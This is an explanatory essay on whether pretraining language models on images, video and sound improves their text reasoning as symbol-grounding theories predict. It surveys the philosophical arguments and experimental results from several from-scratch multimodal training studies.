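# Whether multimodal and video pretraining improved reasoning as grounding theories predict

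## What grounding theories predict when a model gains sight and hearing

Grounding is the link, through perception or action, between a symbol and the thing it stands for. Someone who has peeled oranges has that link for the word "orange". A large language model, the type of system behind ChatGPT, learns mostly by predicting the next piece of text across trillions of words, so its words seem to connect only to other words. Many linguists, philosophers and AI researchers think this deprives the models of meaning, and some think it also limits how well they can reason, meaning how well they solve problems in mathematics, logic and code and unfamiliar puzzles that take several steps. Researchers could test this claim once laboratories began training language models on pictures, sound and video as well as text. If the lack of sight and hearing is what limits the models, supplying those senses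 should help a great deal.

Philosophers disagreed about whether thought depends on the senses long before computers existed. Aristotle held that the soul never thinks without an image, and Hume traced every simple idea back to an impression, while Plato and Descartes thought the intellect could work without the senses. The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, places the debate over language models in this tradition. As Chalmers (2023) notes in *Could a Large Language Model be Conscious?*, philosophers use "grounding" for the way less fundamental things consist of more fundamental ones, and AI researchers use it roughly for processing caused by sensory input and the environment. This section uses the AI researchers' sense.

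### From the dictionary to the octopus

The modern form of the problem dates from 1990, when the psychologist Stevan Harnad argued in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* against the idea that the mind is a symbol system, in which explicit rules combine tokens purely by their shape. An outside reader can interpret such a system as meaningful, but Harnad objected that the meaning stays in the reader's head. He compared the problem to learning Chinese from a Chinese/Chinese dictionary alone, where each entry leads only to more Chinese characters. Harnad thought this would be difficult but possible for someone learning a second language, since codebreakers manage something close to it by relying on a language and a world they already know. He thought it would be impossible for someone learning a first language, which is the machine's position.

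His remedy starts from the senses. Horses project shapes onto the retina, and the mind keeps analogues of those shapes, which he called iconic representations. These are enough to tell one horse from another. To recognise something as a horse, the mind has to reduce the icons to the features that reliably distinguish horses from mules and everything else, which produces a categorical representation. The name "horse" attaches to that representation. Once "horse" and "stripes" are both grounded this way, the string "horse & stripes" can define "zebra", and a person who has never seen a zebra could recognise one on first sight. The rest of the vocabulary inherits its grounding in the same way.

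Harnad argues that a learner needs direct experience only for an elementary set of words, and that other words inherit their grounding when they are defined by combining these. If he is right, a model that gains sight should improve on much more than questions about how things look.

Applying Harnad's argument to today's models requires a separate case. According to *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), Harnad aimed only at symbolic AI, whereas the philosopher John Searle aimed at neural networks too. Searle's Chinese Room has a man who does not understand Chinese answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook. Harnad even proposed using neural networks to find the features that identify something as a horse. A language model is a neural network, so it falls outside his original target, though like the dictionary learner it learns only from text.

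In *Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks on a page. They define meaning as a relation M, the set of pairs (e, i) that match each expression e with a communicative intent i that speakers use it to evoke. Understanding is recovering i from e. They argue that a system trained only on expressions has no signal from which to learn these pairs.

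Bender and Koller imagine two English speakers, A and B, stranded on separate islands and chatting by telegraph. A very clever octopus, O, taps the cable. O has never observed anything on land, but over time it learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and impersonates B. O manages small talk well. But when A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks about B's experience of building it, O can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!" A may well accept that, because A is the one making sense of it. Then a bear attacks, A asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, and O cannot help. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They say more text would not help, since people keep producing new intents and O would have to memorise infinitely many replies.

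That last step is the weakest part of the argument. It assumes that predicting text amounts to storing stimulus-response pairs. If good prediction instead requires a network to build general structure that reflects how sticks, bears and people behave, the infinite number of possible messages is no obstacle. The octopus also overheard only two castaways, while a language model is trained on a large share of what people have written about sticks and bears. "Sufficiently sensitive" has no fixed threshold either, so a defender of the argument can always call a test too easy once a model passes it. Bender and Koller did give the bear prompt to GPT-2, a 2019 model, and got a useless reply, but that is weak evidence about later models.

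They also allow that a system could conceivably learn meaning if its training data pair form with some kind of grounding, to the extent that the data represent communicative intent. They name photographs as one candidate for this grounding.

Bisk, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) built a research programme on that concession in *Experience Grounds Language*. They sort language learning into five "World Scopes": curated text corpora, the whole written internet, perception, embodiment, and social life. Most language research in 2020 was at the internet stage, which they thought was nearing its limits. On LAMBADA, a test in which a model guesses the last word of a passage, models with 1.5 billion to 17 billion parameters scored within a few points of each other, all below 68%. A model ten times larger than the largest of these scored eight points higher but still missed about a quarter of the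 test.

Bisk and colleagues argue that writers leave out what everyone can see, such as the fact that a parking space felt tight because the car was big. A system with endless hours of video would avoid this reporting bias, so they predict that an ideal perceiving agent would generalise to rare cases better than any language-only system could. They write that the gain "should manifest in existing benchmarks" and expect it to be largest on questions nobody has written about, such as whether this car will fit through that tunnel. This prediction is easier to test than most in the grounding literature.

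### Why pictures fall short of a body

Embodiment requires acting on the world as well as seeing it. Bisk and colleagues expect an agent raised on video to fail at "Would a ceramic or paper plate make a better frisbee?", because it has never thrown anything and cannot try. They also ask whether an orange is more like a baseball or a banana. A system may learn from text that oranges and baseballs both roll, and from video some idea of how each one deforms. Only by handling them can it learn their weight and the force involved, and so why an orange is like a baseball to hold but like a banana to peel. Bisk and colleagues sum up the steps by saying that you can't learn language from the radio (meaning the internet), then that you can't learn it from television, and finally that you can't learn it by yourself.

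Evidence about children points the same way. Bender and Koller cite Dutch-speaking children who chose to watch German television but did not learn German, and English-learning infants who picked up the sounds of Mandarin from a live speaker but not from recordings. These findings are about how children acquire language, so they apply only loosely to machines, but they give some reason to doubt that video alone is enough.

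Philosophers of embodiment think grounding requires a body as well as perception. *A Roadmap for Embodied and Social Grounding in LLMs* (2024) argues that embodiment is more than having a physical form. It treats the body as the basis of experience and holds that acting on the world shapes how one perceives it. Systems that control robot bodies come closer to meeting this condition, but a vision-language model does not meet it, because it only takes in images and text and answers in text, however many photographs it trains on. Its results can test the view that perception grounds thought, but they bear only indirectly on the view that a body does.

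### The child's eyes and the model's library

The most quoted argument for sensory data compares the number of bytes a language model and a child take in. Yann LeCun (2024), then chief AI scientist at Meta, presented it on a slide at Harvard. A language model trains on 10 trillion tokens, the word fragments it takes as input. At 2 bytes each, that is 2 × 10¹³ bytes, which would take a person 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours, or 57.6 million seconds. Two million optic nerve fibres at 10 bytes a second each carry 20 megabytes a second, so the child has received about 1.15 × 10¹⁵ bytes, some 58 times as much as the model. In an interview on the Lex Fridman Podcast (*Transcript for Yann Lecun*), LeCun concluded that far more information reaches us through the senses than through language.

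The multiplication is right, but the inputs are uncertain. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun*, a forum post that checks his claims, cites another estimate of the optic nerve's capacity, about 2 megabytes a second for both eyes, which would reduce the child's lead in data to about six times. In a later version of the argument, reported in The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, all the text on the internet comes to about 10¹⁴ bytes and the child has taken in roughly the same amount, so the lead disappears.

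The better objection is that a byte of video is not equivalent to a byte of text. One moment of a child's view of the kitchen is nearly identical to the next, and much of what changes, like the flicker of leaves outside the window, is noise that no learner could predict or would benefit from predicting. LeCun accepts this, and his proposed design, JEPA, predicts an abstract summary of a scene and discards the unpredictable detail. But if most of the bytes can be discarded, their number does not show how much there is to learn.

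*How important is language for human-like intelligence?* (Lupyan, Gentry and Zettersten, 2025) describes vocabularies as compression schemes that many generations have worked on. For example, hardly anyone could invent number words, but everyone learns them easily, and people without them struggle to represent exact quantities even in a culture that uses numbers. On this view, a system that learns to predict language well recovers much of the structure of the world as people have categorized it. The paper also cites deaf children without access to a conventional sign language, who struggle with spatial reasoning and with working out what others believe. People born blind get almost nothing through the visual channel LeCun measures, yet they reason well.

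LeCun's examples of what is missing, from the same slides, are all physical skills: a ten-year-old who can learn to clear the table, a seventeen-year-old who learns to drive in 20 hours, and a cat that plans its jumps. They support the idea that a text-trained system lacks physical competence, but they give no reason to expect that it will be bad at algebra.

The same slippage appears in *Beyond Language Modeling* (Tong, Fan and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta and New York University, including LeCun. It opens with Plato's cave, whose prisoners know only shadows on a wall. Tong and colleagues call text "a lossy compression of reality" that loses physics, geometry and causality, and they write that language models have mastered describing the shadows without ever seeing the objects that cast them. Yet in the same passage they credit training on text with "remarkable reasoning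 capabilities". They also want to train on video because good text is running out and video is not, which would be a sound reason even if grounding theories were false.

### Chalmers's reply

Chalmers challenges the premise that the grounding arguments share, which he calls the sense-thought thesis: necessarily, whoever thinks at some time was able to sense at that time or earlier. He imagines a "pure thinker" that has never sensed anything and has no mental imagery. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a floating man created in mid-air with his eyes covered and his limbs apart, who would still affirm that he exists. Chalmers starts with a pure thinker that only does arithmetic and proves that there are infinitely many primes. This description seems coherent. Chalmers takes what we can coherently conceive to be possible unless something defeats the inference,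 so he looks for defeaters.

For each theory that ties concepts to sensory experience, the environment, tools, the body or motor action, he finds good evidence that *some* thinking depends on that factor. Ruling out the pure thinker would require showing that *all* thinking does, and for mathematics the evidence points the other way.

Chalmers says a pure thinker, one without senses, could not fully grasp *red*, *painful* or *loud*, and arguably not *walking* or *dancing* either. He is inclined to think that part of our concept of space comes from perceiving it, so he treats geometry as a hard case. A pure thinker could still think about logic, number, cause and law, and form structural hypotheses about the physical world. A thinker that only exchanges text could also refer to Barack Obama or to water, because it gets the words from a community that has contact with both.

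This argument is about what is possible. It counters the claim that a system without senses could never think, but, as Chalmers himself says, it does not show that any actual text-trained network thinks. Readers who doubt that whatever is conceivable is possible will find it less convincing.

His later question, whether sensing boosts thinking, matters more for the experiments. In people it sometimes does, since visual imagery can help with mathematics. He predicts that it should not in language models, provided the models are powerful enough and the training information is equal. If someone converted every training image into text and trained a text-only model on the result, it should score about the same on text tasks as a model trained on the images, because a strong model translates easily between the two formats. The condition of equal information matters most because images in an ordinary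 training run add facts that the text lacks, so a gain there would not refute him.

### How pictures and sound get into a language model

Nearly all these models are Transformers, networks that work on sequences of vectors (lists of numbers). For text, a tokenizer cuts the input into words and word fragments and swaps each for a learned vector. Images must also be turned into vectors. Tong and colleagues resize each image to 224 by 224 pixels, and they treat video as a series of images, taking one frame per second. In one of their set-ups, they slice each image into squares of 14 by 14 pixels, which makes 256 tokens of 588 colour values each. More often, a vision encoder, a separate network already trained on images, turns the picture into vectors, and a small extra layer converts these to the format the Transformer uses. For audio, software cuts the recording into very short windows and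 measures the frequencies in each, and an encoder turns those measurements into vectors.

LeCun's comparison can also be made in tokens. At 256 tokens a frame and one frame a second, a four-year-old's 57.6 million waking seconds come to about 15 billion tokens, less than a six-hundredth of the 10 trillion text tokens on his slide. At 30 frames a second, the total would still be under a twentieth. This comparison is weak too, since an image token holds far more numbers than a text token and one frame a second leaves out most motion. But the child receives 58 times as much data as the model when measured in bytes and far less when measured in tokens, which suggests that neither unit measures how much there is to learn.

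Engineers have two main ways to combine text with other kinds of data. In late fusion, they take a language model already trained on text, attach a vision encoder, and train the combination on images paired with words. The original language model, now called the text backbone, can already write, calculate and code. In native multimodal training, one model starts from random values and learns from text, images and video together. Late fusion costs less and protects the language skills, but it is a poor experiment because, as Tong and colleagues point out, it is hard to separate the abilities gained in joint training from those the backbone already had.

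Late fusion is also close to the arrangement Harnad rejected in 1990, a self-contained symbol module with sensors added afterwards. He said that hooking up peripherals in this way "trivializes" the problem, and he wanted meaning to be built up from the senses. A grounding theorist can therefore discount poor results from a late-fusion model more easily than poor results from a natively multimodal one.

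### Four predictions

Testing these predictions requires text-only questions, because nobody disputes that a model with a vision encoder will describe photographs better than a model without one.

The boldest prediction is that *text-only models stall*, meaning that without senses their reasoning improves for a while and then flattens well short of human level. Bender and Koller's octopus thought experiment suggests this, as do the diminishing returns that Bisk and colleagues saw in 2020. Continued gains by text-trained models on new, many-step problems that they could not have memorised would count against it. The prediction needs a clear definition of "text-only", because Bender and Koller allow that unit tests, which pair a program with its correct outputs, provide partial grounding. On that reading, a model that learns by running code is no longer confined to form, and almost no result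 could count against the prediction. The version worth testing defines "text-only" as no images, sound or video.

Bisk and colleagues, and on a natural reading Harnad, imply the more positive prediction that *added senses bring large general gains*, including in mathematics, logic and code. Evidence against this would be a model trained on text and pictures that does no better on such tasks than a model of the same size and design trained on the same text alone. A sensible threshold for "large" is the gain that the same amount of computation would have produced if used to train on more text. A smaller gain would not indicate that perception was what text-only models lacked.

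A more modest view holds that *gains are confined to spatial, physical and sensory matters*. It fits the limits Chalmers sets on pure thinkers, the losses Tong and colleagues list, and LeCun's examples of doing dishes and learning to drive. The view is wrong if algebra and programming improve as much as questions about tunnels and parking spaces, since the gains would then be general. It is also wrong if those questions don't improve. Geometry is a borderline case, so a gain there should not count for much on its own.

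The last prediction is that models will show no gain on questions asked in words. Lupyan and colleagues' view that language already carries the useful abstractions supports it. A reliable improvement from pictures in a well-matched comparison would refute the ordinary version of this prediction. Chalmers's version is harder to refute, because the improvement would also have to persist after the text-only model received written descriptions of the same pictures. If it vanished then, he would be right that the format is unimportant, but engineers would still have good reason to use the pictures, because nobody has written most of those descriptions.

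Someone who thinks meaning requires acting on the world could accept a finding that sight and hearing don't improve a model's reasoning, since a model that takes in video still doesn't act. Bisk and colleagues can't explain a null result on ordinary benchmarks this way, because they said perception alone should improve performance there.

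## Models trained from scratch with and without images and video

Researchers can test these predictions most directly by training two models from scratch on the same text and giving one of them images or video as well. If that model does better on text-only questions, the visual data probably made the difference, since neither model started from a language model that could already reason. Each condition needs its own full training run, which is expensive, so most of these experiments use models far smaller than commercial ones.

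Even this design does not fully isolate the effect of images. A model given images in addition to its text trains on more tokens in total, and usually on more text, because images on the web tend to come with captions. Either difference could produce a gain unrelated to the visual content.

### The same 250 billion tokens of text

In *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026), Wu, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong trained 24 models, one for each combination of six sizes and four data mixtures. Every model trained on 250 billion tokens of text from web pages, books, academic papers and other sources, and six trained on nothing else. The others also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of multimodal data, made up of captioned web images and documents that mix pictures with text. The ratio r of multimodal to text tokens is therefore 0, 0.1,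 0.2 or 0.3.

The models are mixtures of experts, in which most layers hold 128 small sub-networks and the model sends each token to 8 of them. Their sizes range from 71 million to 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), counting only the parameters used for any one token. The models have no separate vision encoder. A single layer turns image patches into vectors, so the models learn whatever they know about seeing in this training run, with the same parameters they use for text. Training scores only their predictions of words, not of image tokens, so they can learn from an image only if it makes the words around it easier to predict.

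Wu and colleagues then tested all the models on 16 text-only benchmarks covering general knowledge, code, mathematics, logic and common sense. The benchmarks include the text-only form of SpatialEval, a test of spatial reasoning. The table gives the final scores, in per cent, of the text-only models and those trained on the most visual data.

| Active parameters | 16-test average, text only | 16-test average, r = 0.3 | SpatialEval, text only | SpatialEval, r = 0.3 |
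|---|---|---|---|---|
| 71 million | 22.8 | 22.3 | 28.2 | 27.9 |
| 128 million | 25.0 | 24.7 | 27.9 | 30.2 |
| 340 million | 30.4 | 30.2 | 26.4 | 32.4 |
| 590 million | 33.6 | 34.3 | 29.9 | 38.9 |
| 874 million | 37.3 | 36.7 | 32.7 | 33.1 |
| 3 billion | 44.8 | 46.0 | 36.0 | 41.4 |

Averaged across tests, the models trained with images scored slightly lower than those trained without them at four sizes and slightly higher at two, and the gap never exceeded 1.3 points. Differences on individual tests were larger but had no consistent direction. At 3 billion parameters, the model trained with images scored 5.6 points higher on MBPP+, a set of short programming tasks, and 4.1 points lower on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language puzzles. At 874 million parameters, it scored 2.1 points lower on MBPP+.

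The strongest evidence for a general gain comes from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. At the two largest model sizes, the models trained on the three mixtures with pictures all beat the text-only model, by 1.7 to 5.2 points. The gain did not carry over to the harder problems in MATH, where the 3-billion-parameter text-only model beat all three.

These comparisons also favor the models trained with images, because those models had up to 30% more training. A fairer comparison, and the one that fits the threshold for a "large" gain, gives both models the same total number of tokens. This is possible for the 3-billion-parameter models because Wu and colleagues published their scores at every 25 billion tokens. They also held the learning rate steady after a short warm-up, so a checkpoint partway through one run can reasonably be compared with one at the same total token count in another.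 At all ten points from 25 to 250 billion total tokens, the text-only model has a higher 16-test average than the model with r = 0.3, though the lead is small, between a quarter of a point and 1.6 points. For reasoning in general, using the same computation to train on more text would have worked slightly better.

### Mazes and maps described in words

Spatial reasoning is the exception. SpatialEval includes questions about navigating a maze and about where things lie on a map, and Wu and colleagues used versions without images. On these two subtasks, the models with r = 0.3 consistently beat the text-only ones. The smallest models hardly differ, and the gap widens as the models grow. Wu and colleagues conclude that the model learned spatial structure from pictures, stored it in parameters it also uses for text, and drew on it to answer the text questions. This is close to what Bisk and colleagues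 predicted for cars and tunnels.

Scores on the whole of SpatialEval also support a gain, but a less regular one. From 340 million parameters upwards, all twelve models trained with pictures beat the text-only model of the same size. This is unlikely to be luck, though the twelve comparisons aren't independent, because each text-only model is the baseline for three of them. The gap doesn't grow with model size here. Averaged over the three mixtures, it is about 6 points at 340 and 590 million parameters and between 2.5 and 4 points at the two larger sizes. The gap doesn't reliably grow with more visual data either. At 874 million parameters, r = 0.3 gives the smallest advantage of the three mixtures.

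The scores are also noisy. The 3-billion-parameter text-only model reached 40.3% after 225 billion tokens, then fell to 36.0% by the end of training. If Wu and colleagues had stopped training a little earlier, the 5.5-point gap in the table's last row would have been much narrower.

### What it costs to match text-only loss

Wu and colleagues also worked out how much extra computation a model needs to learn from pictures without getting worse at predicting text. They measure text prediction with the loss, an average penalty that is lower when the model gives more probability to the word that actually came next.

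Training a model with N active parameters on D tokens takes roughly C = 6ND arithmetic operations. As the computation spent on text grows, the text loss falls along a curve:

L = E + (S / C)^β

Here E is the floor that the curve approaches, β sets how quickly the loss falls, and S is a scale that says how much computation the model needs to get anywhere. Wu and colleagues fitted this curve to all four mixtures at once, with one E and one β for all of them and a separate S for each mixture. Solving for C gives the text computation that a mixture needs to reach a given loss, and when that is divided by what a text-only model needs for the same loss, everything cancels except the two values of S. The result is the compensation factor:

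Γ = S(r) / S(0)

Suppose a laboratory plans a text-only run that uses C₀ of compute, then adds r multimodal tokens for every text token while keeping the model and the text the same. The run now uses (1 + r) × C₀. The factor Γ is the share of this larger amount that the mixed model needs to match the text-only model's loss. The fitted values are 0.952, 0.915 and 0.899 for r = 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3.

A text-only training run with 3 billion parameters and 250 billion tokens takes 6 × (3 × 10⁹) × (250 × 10⁹) = 4.5 × 10²¹ operations. Adding 75 billion multimodal tokens raises this by 30%, to 5.85 × 10²¹. The mixed run needs 0.899 of that total to match the text-only loss, or about 5.26 × 10²¹ operations, which is 16.9% more than the text-only run. For r = 0.1 and 0.2, the extra compute is 4.7% and 9.8%.

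Since Γ is below 1, the mixed model reaches the same text loss with about 10% less computation spent on text, so the multimodal data must be substituting for some of the text. At r = 0.3, each unit of computation spent on multimodal tokens replaces a little over a third of a unit of text computation, compared with about half a unit at r = 0.1, so the returns fall as the share of multimodal data rises. Captioned images therefore help a model learn language, but less than the same amount of plain text does, which agrees with the benchmark averages.

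Wu and colleagues note that the rule compares the best model size for each budget, so a model of fixed size may not recover its loss. They also use the loss on training text as a stand-in for the loss on unseen text, reasoning that the model trains on each token about once.

### Whether extra tokens explain the spatial gain

Wu and colleagues did not train a text-only model on 325 billion tokens, so their largest mixture has no strict comparison, but the intermediate scores allow a partial one. At equal token totals, the 3-billion-parameter model with r = 0.3 leads the text-only model on SpatialEval at six of the ten checkpoints and trails at four, averaging 36.4% against 34.4%. Scores often jump by more than that two-point lead from one checkpoint to the next. Extra training probably accounts for part of the gain in the table, but not all of it. On the 16-test average, the text-only model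 leads at every checkpoint, which makes the spatial result stand out more.

It is harder to rule out that the models learned to navigate mazes from captions rather than images. Captions often describe spatial relations, such as what is on the left, what is behind a fence or which way a road bends. The models trained with images were trained on billions of tokens of multimodal data that included such descriptions, and the text-only models were not.

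*More Than Seeing* (2026) separated the effect of images from that of the accompanying text. It used the same six model sizes as Wu and colleagues and the same budgets of 250 billion text tokens and 75 billion multimodal tokens. The multimodal tokens include text as well as images. The study compared models trained with and without the visual content at matched budgets. Loss on pure text was nearly the same either way, but the visual content helped models predict the words in multimodal documents, and this advantage grew with training compute.

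If the two corpora are alike, Wu and colleagues' models saved text computation mostly because of the captions and documents rather than the images. The images may still have helped with mazes, because a model's average loss over billions of words could stay level while its answers to a few hundred maze questions improved. Training a model on the same captions with the images blanked out, then asking it about mazes and maps in words, would settle this. If the gain disappears, it depended on the images.

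### Half a trillion tokens of video

Wu and colleagues' models never had to predict images, so many supporters of visual training would say that they don't test the main idea. LeCun hopes that a system will learn how the world works by predicting what it will see. Tong and colleagues' experiments come closer to that. Their model learns to predict the next word in text and to remove noise added to images and video frames, which requires some information about what the pictures should contain.

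One study compared a text-only model trained on 520 billion tokens of web text with models trained on the same text plus 520 billion multimodal tokens. One of these models got raw video without text, another got captioned images from the web, and a third got video, captioned images and clips labelled with actions.

The video condition is the cleanest test because the extra data contain no language. At 256 tokens a frame, its 520 billion tokens make up about 2 billion frames, or some 64 years of footage at one frame a second if none of it repeats. That is about 35 times as long as LeCun's four-year-old has been awake. If watching the world for long enough taught a model things that make language easier to predict, some of that benefit should appear in this condition.

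Tong and colleagues measure language with perplexity, which is the loss in a form that is easier to read. If p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token after seeing the ones before it, then over a text of n tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σ log p(xᵢ))

A perplexity of 13 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing among 13 equally likely ones. Tong and colleagues computed perplexity on held-out web text from DCLM, the collection they trained on, and on an in-house collection called Notes. Notes is less similar to the training data, so it tests how well the model predicts unfamiliar writing.

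The model with video had the best perplexity of the three mixtures on both sets, and it beat the text-only model on the web text. On Notes, every mixture did somewhat worse relative to the text-only model. Captioned images gave the worst perplexity. The differences are small, and their direction depends on the design of the network. In a separate series of runs, at 10²¹ operations, a standard network trained on text and images reached a perplexity of 13.3 on web text, against 13.6 for text alone, while a mixture-of-experts version reached 12.3 against 12.0. Tong and colleagues conclude that vision has a minimal effect on language, and these results are consistent with that.

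Tong and colleagues trace most of the harm to the captions. They used a separate model to turn texts into vectors, then measured the distance between the average web page and the average caption in each of three image collections. The original web captions were closest to the web text, at 0.196, followed by Shutterstock's captions at 0.215 and machine-written ones at 0.286. The two more distant sets also raised perplexity more, particularly on Notes. Captions are clipped and unlike ordinary prose, and a model trained on many of them gets slightly worse at predicting ordinary text. This seems to conflict with Wu and colleagues' finding that multimodal data made text slightly easier to learn. The difference may come from documents that mix pictures with running prose, which Wu and colleagues included and Tong and colleagues left out.

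Training on text helps image generation much more clearly than training on images helps with text. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of captioned images. Adding text to a fixed quantity of images improved image generation every time, while adding images to a fixed quantity of text barely changed perplexity. They suggest this is because tests of image generation start from a written prompt, so a model that understands the prompt better draws a better picture. The benefit may depend on learning both together, since *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (2026) found that training on text beforehand did not improve image generation.

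Text also helped models answer questions about pictures. A model trained on 20 billion tokens of such questions and 80 billion tokens of plain text answered them better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of the questions alone. Grounding theories suggest that sensory data should help language, but the benefit in these experiments ran from language to vision.

### Why perplexity could miss a gain in reasoning

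Tong and colleagues did not test their models on text-only reasoning, so these runs don't test Bisk and colleagues' prediction of gains on existing benchmarks. Perplexity averages over every token in a text. Most tokens are easy to guess from grammar or the previous sentence, and only a few depend on physical knowledge, such as whether an object will fit through an opening. A model could improve a good deal on those few while its perplexity barely changed. Wu and colleagues found roughly this pattern, with text loss and average scores about level but a gain on mazes and maps. The perplexity results are therefore evidence against the idea that video makes a model better at language across the board, but they provide little evidence about a narrower gain.

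The network's design may also help explain why Tong and colleagues found little transfer from visual data to text. Each layer of a Transformer has an attention step, in which tokens exchange information, and a feed-forward step, which processes each token on its own. In their default model, text and visual tokens share the attention step but have separate feed-forward weights. The model has 2.3 billion parameters and uses 1.5 billion of them for any one token. When it reads plain text, it doesn't use the visual feed-forward weights, so whatever it learned there about objects and movement can help only through the shared attention.

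Separate weights for text and images cut perplexity from 15.9 to 15.1 in one comparison, a bigger change than pictures made in any of the runs with published figures, and they improved image generation too. A similar separation also tends to develop without being built in. When Tong and colleagues trained a mixture-of-experts model that could send any token to almost any expert, most experts ended up handling text at least three times as often as images. The early layers were the most specialised, and experts that handled both kinds of token became more common in the later ones. If knowledge gained from pictures were very useful for reading, training would have somewhat favoured more sharing. But training favours whatever lowers the loss, and interference may outweigh the benefit of sharing.

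The image encoder is another weak point. Tong and colleagues mostly used SigLIP 2, which other researchers had already trained on images and their captions, and kept its weights fixed while training the main model. The main model therefore did not learn to process raw images itself. It received summaries of each frame from a network that had learned to represent images with the help of language. This differs from Harnad's account, in which names rest on sensory icons.

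Tong and colleagues partly answer this objection with a version that worked on raw pixels, without an encoder. It had the best text perplexity of all the visual formats they tried, but again it was only slightly better than the text-only model. Removing the encoder therefore didn't reveal a large benefit.

### Predicting where a robot will end up

Video produced bigger gains in a navigation test. Tong and colleagues used recordings from small robots that drive around with a camera. The model is given four frames and a movement, written as text with numbers for the distance and the turn, and has to generate what the robot would see afterwards. To plan a route, the researchers sample 120 two-second sequences of eight moves and have the model generate the frames for each. They average the moves of the five sequences whose final frames look most like a picture of the goal, then measure how far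 this planned path strays from the one the robot took.

A model trained on 50 billion tokens of navigation data and 50 billion of plain video planned better than one trained on 100 billion tokens of navigation data alone. Video helped most, but captioned images and even plain text also helped. In another series of experiments, Tong and colleagues fixed the total at 200 billion tokens and varied the share of navigation data from 0.1% to 25%. Performance stopped improving at about 1%. They take this to mean that the model learns how scenes change with movement mainly from general training, and needs only a little navigation data to apply that knowledge.

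That result does show something about what video can teach, but "a little" here means one per cent of 200 billion tokens, which is 2 billion tokens or nearly 8 million frames. The researchers also filled part of the space left by the navigation data with other video clips that had descriptions of the action, so the general training also included information about movement.

The model could also follow instructions that its navigation data had not contained, such as "get out of the shadow!", although the evidence is sample sequences without scores. Navigation takes images as input and produces images as output, so it can't show that visual training improves reasoning in words. The result does make it plausible that a model trained on video learns things about space that a text-only model doesn't. Nobody tested Tong and colleagues' model on mazes described in text, which would have linked their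 result to Wu and colleagues'.

### Training on as many words as a child hears

One of the best arguments for grounding theories is that children, who can see what people are talking about, learn a language from at most 100 million words, while language models need billions. Amariucai and Warstadt (2024), in *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, tested whether sight explains the difference.

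Earlier attempts to add images to language model training had often made the models worse at language. Amariucai and Warstadt suspected that this happened because already trained models were trained further on captions and lost the ability to handle more complex language. To avoid this, they trained eight models from scratch, using Wikipedia images paired with whole article passages as well as captions, and included text-only training throughout. The models covered each combination of text size (10 million or 100 million words) and number of images (none, 40,000, 400,000 or 4 million).

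Their main test was BLiMP, which gives a model two nearly identical sentences and checks whether it prefers the grammatical one. Without images, increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words raised the score from 64.0% to 71.3%. Adding images raised or lowered it by less than a point, with no pattern. On GLUE and SuperGLUE, which test language understanding, the models trained on 100 million words did slightly worse with images than without. A version of perplexity suited to their model also got worse as the number of images increased. They call their results "largely negative".

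This result is weak evidence about grounding, because the models seem not to have acquired any. Amariucai and Warstadt tested whether each model could match a photograph to the right caption out of 1,000, and the models were right 0.1% of the time, the same as random guessing. The same type of model, trained on a larger collection of captioned images, got 32%. So the experiment compared models trained without pictures to models that had seen pictures but failed to connect them to words. Amariucai and Warstadt also ran each condition only once, and they point out that the models with images had extra components during training, which alone could have changed the results. They suggest repeating the runs with random noise in place of the images, a control that would suit the larger studies too.

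Amariucai and Warstadt entered their work in the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition to train language models on about as many words as a child hears. The 2024 competition had a separate track for models that also learn from images. *Findings of the Second BabyLM Challenge* (2024) reports that three teams entered eight models in this track, none beat the organisers' baselines, and the organisers gave no prize. Because nobody had beaten the baselines, the organisers released them again for the next competition (*BabyLM Turns 3*, 2025). Those baselines also take images, so the result shows that it is hard to build a better small multimodal model, not that images are useless for learning language. Under the 2026 rules, given in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026), entrants in the main track may use a text-only or a multimodal dataset of under 100 million words.

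That limit creates its own problem, because caption words count towards it. *Loop Before You Leap* (2026) compared text-only models that read 100 million words of the BabyLM text with multimodal models that read 50 million words of it and 50 million words of captions. The multimodal models' share of the BabyLM text left out film subtitles, Simple Wikipedia and telephone conversations entirely, and the proportion made up of transcripts of people talking with children rose from 28% to 57%. This loss of variety could explain a worse result for a multimodal model, while a better result would have come despite it. Wu and colleagues kept all the text and added pictures, which preserves the variety but gives the multimodal model more training, so a full answer needs both kinds of comparison.

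### Learning to read from pictures of pages

Visual training has produced clearer general gains when the images show text. Language models normally train on words that software has extracted from web pages and documents, a process that loses figures, page layout and the way equations look. Some researchers now train on images of the documents instead. They report that several base models score higher on benchmarks after training on page images than after training on the text of the same documents.

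A scanned page consists mostly of what Bender and Koller call form, since a picture of the word "orange" is no closer to an orange than the typed word is. A model that learns from scanned pages is reading, roughly as a person reads a printed book. The result looks like the one Bisk and colleagues were hoping for because the data are visual and the gain is broad, but the model is learning mostly from text.

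Some of the content on a page isn't text. A photograph of a horse in an encyclopedia is grounding in Harnad's sense, and a diagram of a pulley shows how the parts relate in space. If the gains come from pictures like these, they support grounding theories. But the gains could also come from the layout, such as a number's position in a table row, or from equations that extraction software garbles. In those cases the page images contain more or cleaner information than the extracted text, so Chalmers's prediction of equal scores, which assumes equal information, doesn't apply.

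One way to separate these explanations is to train a model on plain text turned into images, which gives it no photographs or diagrams to learn from. In *See the Text* (2025), researchers did something close to this with a small vision-language model that had already been pretrained. They trained it further on instructions shown as images and compared it with a version trained on typed instructions. The model trained on images improved more on five benchmarks, even though the benchmark questions were typed text, and it used far fewer input tokens in training. The researchers attributed the larger improvement to better generalisation across formats.

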